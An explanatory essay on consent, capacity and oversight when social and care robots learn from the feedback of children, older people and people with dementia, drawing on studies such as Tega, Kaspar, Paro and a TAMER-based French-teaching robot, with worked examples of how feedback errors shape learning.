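# Consent and oversight when robots learn from children, older people and people with cognitive impairment

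## Robots that learn from the people who use them

A learning robot keeps changing its behaviour during use, in response to signals from the people around it. Researchers and companies have built such robots as tutors for young children, therapy animals for nursing homes and helpers for people who need care. The people these robots learn from therefore include children, frail older people and people with dementia. It is often unclear who can consent to this learning, what the consent covers and who should monitor the robot afterwards.

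*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in three preschool classrooms near Boston. One at a time, children aged three to five played a tablet game that taught Spanish words with Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear. When a child touched the right picture, Tega might act excited and call out "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", or it might yawn or do nothing. Commercial software used a smartphone beside the robot to score how pleased and how engaged the child looked. High scores made Tega more likely to respond the same way in similar moments, and low scores made it less likely. Nine of the children whose results the researchers analysed played with a robot that learned this way, in up to seven short sessions. By the end, its responses differed greatly from child to child.

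### How the loop works

Every robot that learns from its users follows the same loop. It registers a situation, takes an action, receives feedback, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. It then repeats the loop with the slightly changed policy.

For Tega, the situation consisted of four facts: how pleased the child looked, how engaged the child looked, whether the child had touched the tablet in the previous five seconds, and whether the last answer was right. These allowed 24 combinations, and Tega had seven possible actions, which were six displays of mood and no response. The policy was a table with a score for every action in every situation. After each response, a standard rule from reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial, error and reward, raised or lowered the relevant score slightly. At first, the table made Tega mostly mirror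 the child's mood.

Robots can also learn from touch. Paro is a robot in the shape of a baby harp seal, built for therapy at the Japanese research institute AIST. It treats stroking as good and beating as bad, and links the touch to its own behaviour at the time. Wada, Shibata and colleagues (2004) explain in *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* that Paro gradually adapts to its owner's preferences in this way. AIST's *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* reports that 4,000 Paros are in use in more than 30 countries.

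In *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) argue that it is unrealistic for manufacturers to ship a finished care robot instead of one that learns from its users, because nobody can program every function in advance, each person needs different help, and one person's needs change over time.

### What counts as feedback

Feedback is explicit when the person means it as a message to the robot. Moorman and colleagues designed an experiment around a robot that learns from the green and red buttons on a remote control. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children tell a robot whether its answer was right or wrong. Feedback is implicit when the robot learns from something the person does anyway, as Tega did with faces. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trains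 a simulated robot arm on signals decoded from brain activity. Paro falls somewhere in between, because a woman who strokes the seal does so on purpose but probably without thinking of it as training.

Implicit feedback, such as facial expressions, poses a bigger problem for consent than button presses do, because hardly anyone can choose to withhold it. Young children, such as four-year-olds, are the least able to do so.

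Smiles, strokes and button presses are all evaluative feedback, which grades what the robot has done, whereas a demonstration shows it what to do, for instance when someone guides its arm through a task. Bıyık (2025), in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, notes that teaching a general-purpose robot a new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations by experts who operate it remotely, and that people often find it easier to say which of two attempts they prefer. Evaluative feedback therefore allows people who could never give an expert demonstration, including nearly every child and most people in a care home, to train robots. However, each judgement carries little information, so the robot may need many more judgements than demonstrations, and more time with the person who gives them. The robot also has to find the behaviour by itself, and the trainer may not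 foresee what it will learn to do.

People also do not always give feedback in the way the algorithm is designed to use it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative messages with a mouse. The instructions described these messages as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. The algorithm could not use hints and treated every reward as feedback on the current state. About 70 per cent of the rewards were positive, and most participants gave more positive than negative feedback well before Sophie was getting much right. All but one participant eventually taught the task, so the mismatch did little harm there. But many participants misjudged what their signals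 did even though they had, on average, some experience of machine learning, and a preschooler or a person with dementia is unlikely to judge it better.

### One robot or many

Personalisation uses a person's feedback to change only that person's robot, whereas in pooled training a developer combines feedback from many users into a model that also serves other people. Bıyık describes how a general model first learns from a large body of data at the factory, and the owner's feedback adapts the robot after delivery. Whether that feedback also goes back to the manufacturer depends on the robot's design and the contract, and the user cannot tell by watching the robot.

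Several people may share one robot. At the day centre where Wada and colleagues tested Paro, a robot seal, up to eight people sat round a table with it in the middle. Whatever Paro learned there, it learned from all of them, so one woman's rough handling could change how it behaved with her neighbour. Users may also want different things. Bıyık's group models feedback from several people as a mixture of distinct preferences, because the feedback does not cluster around one answer.

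### The user as trainer

A person who uses a learning robot also trains it. The robot talks to her, watches her and perhaps comforts or annoys her, and it learns from her reactions. Her consent to its company does not cover training it, which raises different concerns. As someone the robot affects, she has reason to care about injury, privacy and attachment. Training it also gives her reason to care how others use her reactions, what the robot becomes and whom it will deal with later.

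Research ethics has a method for deciding whose consent is needed. Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026), in *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, advise researchers to start by identifying the people whose data they will obtain through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable data they will use. They give the example of a module that trains family doctors on cognitive impairment. If the researcher wants to know whether the module makes doctors more confident, the doctors are the participants. If the researcher also wants to know whether those doctors' patients are more likely to receive a diagnosis, the patients are participants too.

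This test covers a child whose face supplies a learning robot's reward. It would also cover a nurse whose praise the robot picks up while it sits on a resident's lap. It does not obviously cover a child who plays a year later with a robot that learned from other children's faces, if nobody collects data from that child.

### Children, older people and people with dementia

Consent is permission that a person gives for herself, voluntarily and with understanding. It requires capacity. Cardiff University's *mental capacity*, a guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005, explains capacity as the ability to understand the facts relevant to a specific decision, keep them in mind, weigh them up and communicate a choice. Because capacity depends on the decision, Largent and colleagues warn researchers never to say simply that someone "lacks capacity". The same person may be able to decide whether to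 give a one-off interview about her day centre but not whether to join a trial of a new Alzheimer's drug.

Someone who cannot give legally valid consent can still agree (assent) or refuse (dissent), in words or behaviour. For children, the US federal research rules, published online in the eCFR, require affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. Assent does not authorise anything without proxy consent, which is permission from a parent, relative or legal representative who tries to choose either what the person would have chosen or what is best for them.

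Children gain capacity gradually, but the law sets an age threshold. The US rules treat everyone below the legal age of consent for the procedure in question as a child, whether four or fourteen. If a robot stayed with a family for ten years and learned from a child, the parents would decide everything at the start, but the child could decide nearly everything by the end.

*Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* (2024) points out that in some people with dementia, decision-making capacity fluctuates, declines over time and differs from one decision to the next. A diagnosis alone does not show that a person lacks capacity, and Largent and colleagues stress that many people with dementia can make their own decisions about research.

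Most older people have capacity, and age alone is no evidence against it. Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011), in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, reviewed 43 studies of decisions about medical treatment and found incapacity in 2.8 per cent of healthy older people, compared with 26 per cent of adults in hospital medical wards. Users of care robots are often frail or ill, so their rate of incapacity may be higher than 2.8 per cent, and agreeing to treatment is a different decision from agreeing to train a robot. The figures still support the advice to doctors in *10 Principles of Geriatric Psychiatry* (2025) to assume capacity until there is proof otherwise.

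A single group of robot users can include people with and without dementia. Wada and colleagues studied 23 women aged 73 to 93, of whom 15 had no dementia, six had slight or "slightly high" dementia, and two had severe dementia. The researchers explained the purpose and procedure to the women and obtained their approval. When someone could not answer questions, the researchers asked nursing staff who knew her well.

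### Four permissions

The parents of all 34 children who enrolled in the Tega study signed consent forms. When they signed, the researchers could have described the robot's starting policy, which mostly mirrored the child's mood. For the children with a learning robot, that policy was soon out of date, and Gordon and colleagues report that the new one was still changing after seven sessions. The central difficulty with consent to a learning robot is that people give permission before anyone knows what it will learn. Drug trials are uncertain too, but the compound participants take stays the same from week to week.

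How much this matters depends on how the robot's behaviour could change. Tega's could not change in any very alarming way, because its speech was pre-recorded and learning only selected among seven kinds of response, all of which a parent could have seen beforehand. Developers can also rule out some behaviour. According to AIST, Paro does not react with displeasure when a patient with dementia hits it, because such a reaction might bring on a crisis. A general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from everyday language has no short list of possible responses, so an honest description of what its user is agreeing to will be much vaguer.

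One signature also covers at least four things that a person might want to decide separately: whether to be with the robot, whether to be recorded by it, whether to train their own robot, and whether to train a model that serves other people.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Arnold and Scheutz's finding that consent to robots involves touch, closeness and gaze, none of which appears in standard models of informed consent. It also cites Lintvedt's finding that robotics research conflates physical and informational privacy. A person may like having a warm, furry robot on her lap but object to it keeping a record of her.

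She may also not notice that it does. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out that a robot can close its eyes and keep observing through cameras placed elsewhere. They doubt that even well-informed people can respond rationally to social robots. Tega's makers logged all the system's data continuously for later analysis.

A robot can record people without learning from them. In the Tega study, nine of the 18 children in the main comparison played with a robot whose policy never changed, though the software still measured their faces. In principle, a robot could also learn without keeping a recording, for example by adjusting its policy in response to being stroked and storing only the adjusted policy.

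Training a model for others differs from adapting a robot to its own user because the results appear elsewhere. A father can watch how his daughter's robot behaves and put it away if he dislikes the changes, but this does not take back what she has already contributed to a shared model, and he cannot see what that model does in other people's homes. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a woman with dementia might well be able to decide that she wants a robot seal beside her but be unable to weigh the use of her reactions in a commercial product. Everyone in the room will understand if she pushes the seal away, but she has no comparable gesture for refusing to train a model that serves strangers.

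## Children who train classroom and therapy robots

Some children train a robot on purpose, by pressing a button when it gets something right. Others train one without meaning to, because it learns from their faces or their mistakes while they play. A child who presses a button has a chance to understand what she is doing. Her feedback is also easier to assess, because researchers can compare her verdict on a French word with the correct translation, but they have no correct answer to compare a smile with.

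### Teaching a robot French

For *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, Imene Tarakli and three colleagues recruited 58 pupils aged eight and nine at one UK primary school to teach French to JD, a small humanoid robot with a childlike voice. A week before the main session, JD greeted the class and danced. The children took turns teaching it the French names of fruits and could ask questions about it. Two days before the main session, their teachers taught them the material.

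In the main session, each child sat with a robot and a tablet for 15 rounds. The tablet showed a question with three possible answers, the robot chose one, and the child pressed a button to mark it right or wrong. The robot's eyes then turned green or red. A child who was unsure could press a help button to see the material.

In the vocabulary game, the robot had to find the French words for five parts of the body. In the grammar game, it had to sort words as masculine, feminine or plural by their article, such as *la* or *les*. Each child taught the robot in one game and practised the other alone on a tablet, so each game had its own comparison group. The researchers excluded one child who had scored zero on the first test and lost others to technical faults and mistyped codes, which left 53 children.

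The robot learned through TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone published in 2009 for training a machine with a person's approval and disapproval. The program stores a value, Q, for each possible answer to each question. After every verdict it replaces Q with a new value, Q′:

Q′ = Q + α(h − Q)

Here h is the child's verdict, +1 for right and −1 for wrong. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest verdict. *Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, describes the remaining steps. All values start at zero, the robot always gives the answer with the highest value, and the program resets everything for the next child. The personalisation therefore lasted only one session, after which the robot lost the French it had learned, and no child's feedback affected another child's robot.

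The children's feedback was right 89 per cent of the time in the vocabulary game and 74 per cent in the grammar game, or roughly 13 and 11 rounds out of 15. Accuracy varied much more between children in grammar (standard deviation 29 percentage points) than in vocabulary (13 points).

The evidence that teaching the robot helped the children learn is less clear than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports better retention among the children who taught, "especially on the grammar task", but the results section shows a significant difference only in vocabulary. Two weeks later, the children who had taught the robot scored on average 0.9 points higher in vocabulary than on their first test, while those who had practised alone scored 1.7 points lower. Tarakli's thesis also claims the advantage for vocabulary only.

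Even the vocabulary result needs some caution. The thesis shows that the children who taught the robot started with an average score of 0.54, against 0.64 for those who practised alone, so they had more room to improve. Much of the difference in the groups' progress also comes from the decline in the comparison group. A parent deciding whether a child should take part could reasonably expect an enjoyable lesson that does no harm to the child's French, but not much more.

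### What wrong feedback does to the robot

Suppose the question is the French for "head", the options are *tête*, *pied* and *ventre*, and α is 0.5. If the robot says *pied* and the child marks it wrong, the value of *pied* falls from 0 to −0.5. The other two answers are still at 0, so the robot tries one of them next time. If it says *tête* and the child approves, the value of *tête* rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875 with further approval. If the child makes no mistakes, the robot will find the right answer by its third attempt. With five words and 15 rounds, each word comes up three times on average, so the vocabulary game was just about long enough.

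Suppose the child judges an answer correctly with probability p, whether the answer is right or wrong. A right answer then receives +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which averages 2p − 1. Each verdict moves the answer's value part of the way towards +1 or −1, so over many rounds the value hovers around that average. The average is 0.78 for a child who is right 89 per cent of the time and 0.48 for one who is right 74 per cent of the time. The values of wrong answers hover equally far below zero, so the robot can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

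However, a child one standard deviation below the grammar average is right only 45 per cent of the time. The values the robot learns from her settle at −0.10 for right answers and +0.10 for wrong ones, so she teaches it to prefer wrong answers.

The table compares several imaginary trainers. The last column gives the chance that the robot ranks the right answer first after a question has come up three times, assuming that α is 0.5 and that the robot picks at random between tied answers.

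| Child's feedback | Right answers settle at | Wrong answers settle at | Chance of learning the right answer in three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | +1 | −1 | 100% |
| Right 89% of the time | +0.78 | −0.78 | 82% |
| Right 74% of the time | +0.48 | −0.48 | 61% |
| Right 45% of the time | −0.10 | +0.10 | 29% |
| Praises everything | +1 | +1 | 33% |
| Rejects everything | −1 | −1 | 33% |

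If a child praises every answer, the robot's first answer gains a positive value and the robot never tries the alternatives. It has a one in three chance of having guessed right, and extra rounds only push the value of that guess closer to 1. If a child instead makes random mistakes but is right more often than not, a lower learning rate and many more rounds would largely cancel the errors out. Constant praise can also be hard to spot as a problem, because an observer who sees the robot answer consistently and the child approve might well conclude that the lesson had worked.

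Even inconsistent praise can keep the robot giving wrong answers. If a child accepts more than half of the wrong answers, those answers have an average value above zero, and the robot is unlikely to try one it has not yet given. If a child rejects everything, the robot keeps rotating through all three answers and never settles on one.

Many real mistakes follow neither pattern. A pupil who believes that *ventre* means "head" will approve that answer every time, so the robot will learn her misconception, and more rounds will strengthen it. The researchers could detect such errors because their software contained the right answers and logged whether each verdict was correct. The robot could have used the same answers, but it had to start without them so that the child could teach it.

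The average accuracy gives some indication of how many pupils praised everything, though it does not show which kinds of mistake they made. A child who praised everything would be right about 33 per cent of the time, because that is how often the robot's first guess is correct. This is more than four standard deviations below the vocabulary average, so probably hardly anyone did it in that game. It is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the grammar average, so a few children may have done it there.

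The pupils' median time per round in the vocabulary game also fell, from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 in the last five, and they almost stopped using the help panel. The researchers interpret this as growing skill, but it could also mean that some children had stopped checking.

### Six toys and a robot called Kaspar

Another experiment used Kaspar, a humanoid robot long used with autistic children. Thirty typically developing children, aged seven and eight, and nine autistic children taught it in groups of two to four. The children put three toy animals in front of Kaspar, which had six animal names stored but not matched to the toys. It pointed at a toy and guessed its name, and a child pressed a green button for right or a red one for wrong. Before each guess, Kaspar told the children how sure it was, from having no idea to being certain.

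Over 25 sessions and 314 guesses, the children taught Kaspar every name they set out to teach. Each name took two to seven attempts, 4.2 on average, with no difference between the two groups of children. This mainly confirms that the children pressed the correct button, rather than that they taught well. Kaspar went through the names until it reached the right one, then repeated it once as confirmation. With six names and accurate feedback, that takes two to seven attempts, depending on luck, and 4.5 on average.

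The children pressed the wrong button only six times, and no child did so more than once. In five of these cases, the child praised a wrong guess. In one, Kaspar guessed that a striped toy cat was a tiger, another child agreed, and the child with the buttons pressed green. Kaspar then repeated "tiger" with more confidence. Once the group noticed the mistake, the child pressed red and Kaspar stopped using the name.

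Kaspar could recover so quickly because the researchers had chosen a high learning rate, 0.6, which gives the latest press a lot of weight. The TAMER rule also gives the latest press more weight than the one before, so one "right" followed by one "wrong" leaves an answer's value at −α², which is below zero whatever the learning rate. A high rate makes a robot easy to correct, but it also lets a single careless press mislead it.

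A child alone with a robot might not match the accuracy of about 98 per cent, because here other children watched each press and an adult repeated Kaspar's guesses and pointed out the mistake about the tiger. The equipment also affected accuracy. At first the buttons were on a small key fob, and children sometimes pressed one by accident or hit the wrong one. The researchers replaced it with two large buttons on a box and added a beep to confirm each press. One pair of autistic children still had difficulty because one child was easily distracted and lost interest when he was not leading the game.

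### Do children praise too readily?

Five mistakes out of six are too few to establish a bias towards praise, but psychologists have found something similar in young children's answers to yes-or-no questions, and "Was that right?" is one. In Fritzley and Lee's *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003), two-year-olds consistently leaned towards "yes" when asked about familiar and unfamiliar objects. The results for three-year-olds were mixed. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias when they understood the question, but leaned towards "no" when they did not.

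The early preference for "yes" appears in several cultures. Okanda and colleagues (2013), in *Three and 4 year old children's response tendencies to various interviewers*, cite studies that found it among two- and three-year-olds in Canada, Hungary, Japan and Vietnam. Mehrani and Peterson (2017), in *Interviewing preschoolers*, tested 177 Iranian children aged two to six and found that they tended to comply with the question, though the effect of its wording varied with age.

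If these findings carry over to robots, a two-year-old with a green button may well praise everything, and a five-year-old who does not understand the task may reject everything, so the robot would learn nothing from either child. The pupils who taught JD were well past the age at which the studies find a general preference for "yes", which fits their high accuracy in vocabulary.

However, judging someone else's answer may be harder than answering a question about an object. *Speech rehabilitation in children with cochlear implants* describes a task in which children judged whether a word had been pronounced correctly. Both children with implants and children with typical hearing were more likely to accept a wrong pronunciation than to reject a right one. The researchers suggest that rejecting an item requires holding back an automatic response, which children of that age may not yet do well.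 Another explanation they offer is that children are used to hearing correct speech from adults. This second explanation would apply less to a robot that introduces itself as a beginner.

Preschoolers often switch their answer when someone repeats a question in a neutral tone, and *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* links this to whether they think the person asking knows the answer. A learning robot has to repeat the same question many times. A child may not assume that a beginner robot knows the answer, but may well think an adult does if the adult stands beside the robot and repeats its guess.

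Therapy robots often work with autistic children or children with other developmental conditions, for whom there is less evidence. The review *Children's answering of yes/no questions* notes relatively little research on children with developmental delay, and findings from nine children who worked with the robot Kaspar do not fill that gap.

Asking children for a rating instead of a yes or no would not solve the problem. After the French games, the pupils rated their enjoyment from one to five stars, and the averages were between 4.2 and 4.3 in both games, with or without the robot. The researchers call this a ceiling effect, meaning the answers bunch at the top of the scale and hide any differences. They say it is common in studies with young children. A robot that used these ratings as its reward would get nearly the same score whatever it did, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

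### Learning from faces

One way to avoid these biases is not to ask the child. Tega, the furry robot that played Spanish word games with preschoolers, learned from software that scored their facial expressions. Gordon and colleagues combined two scores into its reward, weighting engagement at 60 per cent and pleasure at 40 per cent. Engagement was scored from 0 to 100, and they converted pleasure to the same scale from its original range of −100 to 100.

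The pleasure score rose by 7 points from the first session to the last among the nine children whose robot adapted to them, and fell by 18 points among the nine whose robot did not. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups were very small. The researchers had not expected personalisation to affect engagement, because almost nothing the robot did with its face and body had changed the pleasure score in the short term.

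The exception was a long, expressive yawn, after which children looked more pleased but less engaged. The reward formula counted one point of engagement as much as three points on the original pleasure scale, so whether Tega learned to yawn depended on how the researchers had weighted the two scores. Adults had also decided which of the children's reactions the robot should seek.

Tega also had to experiment on the children to learn. In the first session, the program chose its emotional response at random three times out of four, and from the third session on it did so a quarter of the time. The possible responses included displays of frustration and boredom. A child who trains a robot this way will sometimes encounter behaviour that nobody has selected as good for her, though this mattered little with Tega because its responses were mild.

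Learning from faces has gaps too. The software produced scores only when it detected a face, so Tega got no feedback from a child who turned away. The software also never registered a child as unhappy for long. That reflects well on the sessions, but it meant Tega's responses to unhappy children hardly changed in two months, so the robot learned almost nothing about how to treat a child who is upset.

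Park, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, put the robot Tega in 12 classrooms for three months. The study included 67 children aged four to six who were bilingual or still learning English. For 22 of them, Tega told stories that it chose to suit each child. Another 22 heard stories from a fixed programme, and the remaining 23 had no robot. After each story, Tega invited the child to retell it, and software analysed the child's words and grammar.

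Half of Tega's reward came from the child's learning, measured by the new words and sentence structures she used in her retelling. The other half came from her engagement, which combined how animated her face was with whether she answered Tega's questions. The researchers divided each child's range of expression into four levels. An answer earned 25 points at the lowest level and 100 at the highest, while silence earned between −100 and −25. A shy child who visibly enjoyed the story but did not answer would therefore have lowered Tega's reward for choosing it.

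The children whose robot adapted learned the most. In a final test on words from the stories, they made errors on 51 per cent of items, compared with 61 per cent for children whose robot followed a fixed programme and 75 per cent for children without a robot. This is better evidence of benefit than the French study provides, but it does not show that reading faces helped, because the reward combined expressions with answers and retellings, and the study did not include a version without the faces.

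It is also uncertain how much a child's face reveals about their engagement. Park and colleagues found that children looked more animated just before they tried to answer a question than before they stayed silent. The effect was statistically significant but very small across all the children, at 0.095 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, and it came mostly from the group with the adaptive robot. The researchers had earlier noticed that the normal range of expression varies widely from child to child, so they used the first session to set the four levels separately for each one. If a child was ill or shy that day, Tega would have started with misleading levels.

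These systems also need a lot of data. Tega had to learn roughly 120 combinations of situation and action, but with around 423 story sentences per child, each combination came up fewer than four times on average. Its policy was still changing when the study ended. Gordon and colleagues had also found that several weeks with a child were not enough for the learning to settle. A single inspection at the end of a trial therefore shows only such a robot's state on that day.

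### Mistakes, speech and other signals

A robot can adapt to how a child learns without reading her face. For *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (2019), Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues placed robots for about a month in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven. The robot gave them space-themed maths problems and adjusted the difficulty and its feedback to each child's pattern of learning. All the children improved at maths, and most families described the robot as useful and adaptable.

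Performance is in some ways a safer signal than facial expression. A wrong answer to a sum means much the same for every child, but autistic children's expressions vary a great deal and may not fit the patterns the software uses. Therapists also care whether a child is enjoying herself or close to distress, which a robot cannot detect by tracking correct answers.

Therapy projects usually involve an adult in such judgements. *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* (2024) describes the aim as a robot that needs less input from the therapist but leaves them in control of the session.

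More recent work tries to let trainers tell a robot more than whether it was right or wrong. Tarakli's thesis presents ECLAIR, a system in which a large language model sorts a spoken comment into a verdict on the last action, a correction of it and advice for the next one. For example, "No, turn left" becomes a negative verdict plus advice to go left. ECLAIR addresses the problem Thomaz and colleagues found with Sophie, the simulated cook, whose algorithm could not recognise when people were using rewards as hints.

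ECLAIR was designed with children's natural way of teaching in mind, but in the thesis, university students tested it. Tarakli warns that results from young adults may not hold for children, whose self-control and understanding of robots are still developing. A language model would also add a step at which the robot could misread a child. Someone would have to check the model's interpretation of her sentence, whereas anyone can see what she told the robot when she presses a red button.

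### What the children knew

The pupils knew they were teaching JD because the researchers told them so during the first visit and again in the lesson, and let them practise with the same buttons. Their parents had consented beforehand, and the children gave verbal assent on the day, after they had met the robot, tried the task and had a chance to ask questions. This gave them a much better basis for deciding than a description alone.

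This openness complicated the experiment. Preparing to teach can improve learning, and every child expected to teach the robot in one of the games, so the comparison groups may have benefited too. Tarakli suggests this as one reason why the immediate test results did not differ significantly.

An adult also explained to the children who taught Kaspar that the robot could learn from them and what each button meant. The children could follow Kaspar's progress through its remarks about how sure it was. All their parents had given written consent.

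The researchers in both Tega studies report parental consent, but not what they told the children about the robot's learning. Perhaps they explained it and left this out of a short paper. Nine of the 34 children in Gordon and colleagues' study were still learning English and did not follow spoken directions from the robot or the researchers. They could hardly have followed a spoken explanation in English of how the robot used their faces.

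The difference comes partly from the type of feedback. Someone has to tell a child what a robot's buttons are for before the robot can learn from them, but a robot that reads faces works just as well when the child doesn't know it is doing so. Researchers may even have a reason not to explain this, because a child who knows that her smile affects Tega may start to smile on purpose. That would make the scores a poorer measure of how she feels, but it would also give her some say in what the robot learns.

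A simple explanation seems possible even for four-year-olds. They could watch Tega respond to a researcher's smile and then to a blank face, much as the older pupils practised with the names of fruits. It would be harder to explain that the robot keeps changing from week to week, or that software stores the scores after the game. The French study avoided part of this difficulty by erasing what the robot had learned after every session, so a child needed to understand only that session's 15 rounds.

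## Older people and people with dementia as trainers of care robots

A care robot mostly needs to learn things that nobody can look up, such as whether a woman likes music at breakfast or prefers to do up her own buttons. Researchers could check a pupil's judgement of a French word, but the woman is the authority on her own preferences, so other people cannot easily correct her feedback. If the robot misinterprets it, the mistake may last a long time.

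### Older people who decide for themselves

Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023), in *Situated Participatory Design*, worked with nine residents, aged 77 to 94, of a senior living facility in the American Midwest. All could consent for themselves, and many had trouble moving, gripping, seeing or hearing. The residents first planned, with the robot in front of them, how it should do small jobs such as bringing a cup of water or picking something up from the floor. The robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, then did these jobs several times among the residents' own belongings, controlled by a hidden operator.

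The residents' plans for the robot differed considerably from what they preferred once it carried them out. Changing one's mind about a robot is therefore not a sign of impairment. The difference also suggests that people guide a robot better by reacting to its behaviour than by describing what they want in advance, which is an argument for robots that learn. However, the operator made the changes to the robot's behaviour in this study, so it does not show how well a learning algorithm would have used the same reactions.

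Older people can also teach robots directly. In *PODER*, Cruz-Sandoval, Murakami and colleagues (2025) cite projects in which older adults programmed a humanoid robot's movements, expressions and sounds, or taught a robot arm by guiding it by hand. They warn against conflating older adults with people who have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia.

One study suggests that cognitive impairment need not stop someone from directing a robot. Six people with mild cognitive impairment and one who had just received a dementia diagnosis, aged 62 to 91, each programmed a tabletop robot with a researcher's help throughout. They drew its facial expressions, wrote its lines, watched it perform and revised the program until they were satisfied. The researchers had planned one-hour sessions, but most lasted at least an hour and a half because participants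 wanted to try more. Participants rated the system's usability at 68 out of 100, which is about average.

Programming lets people see a behaviour and reject it before the robot adopts it. A robot that learns from smiles offers no such preview.

### Which care robots learn

Developers describe many care robots as personalised, but few of them are learning robots. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, use the word for anything that fits a robot to its user, including calling her by name. Several of the robots they discuss depend on a person to do the fitting:

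- JESSIE is a tabletop robot that teaches people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia to work around memory problems. Clinicians choose the activities and specify how the robot should react.
- Spoonbot looks like a radio and helps people with late-stage dementia who have trouble eating. It uses movements for them to copy, along with their favourite music.
- MARIO encourages people to talk about their past, using information that relatives and carers have provided.

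The robot seal Paro learns from how people touch it. Kubota and colleagues cite evidence that Paro reduces stress and anxiety. They also cite concerns about irritability, hallucinations and disinhibition in people with severe dementia, and about overstimulation in groups, but they do not link these problems to Paro's learning.

Robots that people have recently tried at home also follow fixed scripts. In *CARMEN*, Bouzida, Kubota and colleagues describe a robot that takes people with mild cognitive impairment through the same sequence of steps in every session. The researchers hope it will eventually learn from its users. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a robot with nine people with dementia for a week. It asked about places and hobbies they had mentioned beforehand, but the researchers had generated all its speech before delivering the robot. One participant, Ray, noticed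 that the questions were predetermined. Another, Gideon, had expected the robot to react to his answers.

Some robots adapt without learning. *The use of socially assistive robots* (Tapus, Ţǎpuş and Matarić, 2009) presented an early adaptive robot for people with dementia. According to *Methods for Robot Behavior Adaptation for Cognitive Neurorehabilitation* (Kubota and Riek, 2021), it made a game harder when the player answered faster and more accurately, and easier when she did badly. A rule of this kind responds to the player's current performance but doesn't learn about her over time. Players became more engaged and performed better at the harder levels. *The role of physical embodiment of a therapist robot* (2009) reports that people in an eight-month pilot with a music game preferred the physical robot to a simulated one.

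Researchers have mostly used simulated patients to test robots that learn. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy Based on a Developed Model*, wrote a program that simulates a person with dementia. Each action by the robot has some probability of changing the simulated person's mood, her confusion and the relevance of her answers. The robot learned by trial and error when to repeat a question, explain it or offer comfort. If she stayed confused or upset, it let her lead the conversation.

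*A Simulated Experiment to Explore Robotic Dialogue Strategies for People with Dementia* (2021) relied on simulation. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) leaves evaluation with people with dementia to future work. In *Cognitive System Framework for Brain-Training Exercise based on Human-Robot Interaction*, Andriella, Torras and Alenyà used simulated patients and able volunteers in a laboratory to test a robot that adjusts how much help it gives in a number-sorting exercise.

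Training a robot in simulation spares patients its early mistakes. However, the robot is trained on simulated reactions that the researchers have chosen, and a real patient may react quite differently when it repeats a question for the third time.

The evidence that robot sessions can help people with dementia is stronger than the evidence that the sessions work better when the robot learns. *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (Lim and Oh, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 66 people at day care centres in Korea. Average scores on a test of cognitive function rose by 3.9 points after 12 sessions with the robot PIO, compared with 0.1 points under usual care. The trial compared the whole programme with usual care, so it could not show whether a robot that learns from feedback would do better than one that does not.

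### Why common learning methods fit dementia badly

Most learning methods assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay the same. Dementia changes both, sometimes within a day. Kubota and colleagues give the example of "sundowning", in which people become more confused, anxious and agitated later in the day.

Suppose a woman enjoys a song in the morning but finds it distressing in the evening. A robot uses the same update rule as the one in the French lessons, counting her pleasure as +1 and her distress as −1. After many happy mornings, the song's value is close to 1. If the learning rate is 0.5, two bad evenings reduce it to about −0.5, so the robot avoids the song the next morning, when she would have liked it. If the rate is 0.1, the value falls only to about 0.62 and the robot keeps playing the song. But if the song now distresses her at any time of day, the lower rate means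 she will have to hear it seven times before its value drops below zero.

No learning rate solves both problems, because the robot cannot distinguish a bad evening from a lasting change. It could keep separate scores for mornings and evenings, but each score would then be based on fewer reactions. Tega, the robot that learned from preschoolers' faces, had 168 scores to learn, and splitting them into morning and evening scores would have doubled that number.

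The time of day at which training sessions take place also matters. For *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, Moharana, Panduro and colleagues generally had to do their research with carers early in the morning because of sundowning, the worsening of confusion late in the day. A robot trained only at that hour would learn how people react when they are least confused, and might apply those lessons in the evening.

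A new robot also has to try things out before it has learned much about its user. Tega's random early responses were mild, but a person with dementia may find a loud noise or sudden movement hard to bear. Kubota and colleagues point out that, to experiment safely, a robot may need information about how severe the person's dementia is and how much noise or movement they can tolerate. Developers can limit the robot to harmless actions, but this reduces what it can learn.

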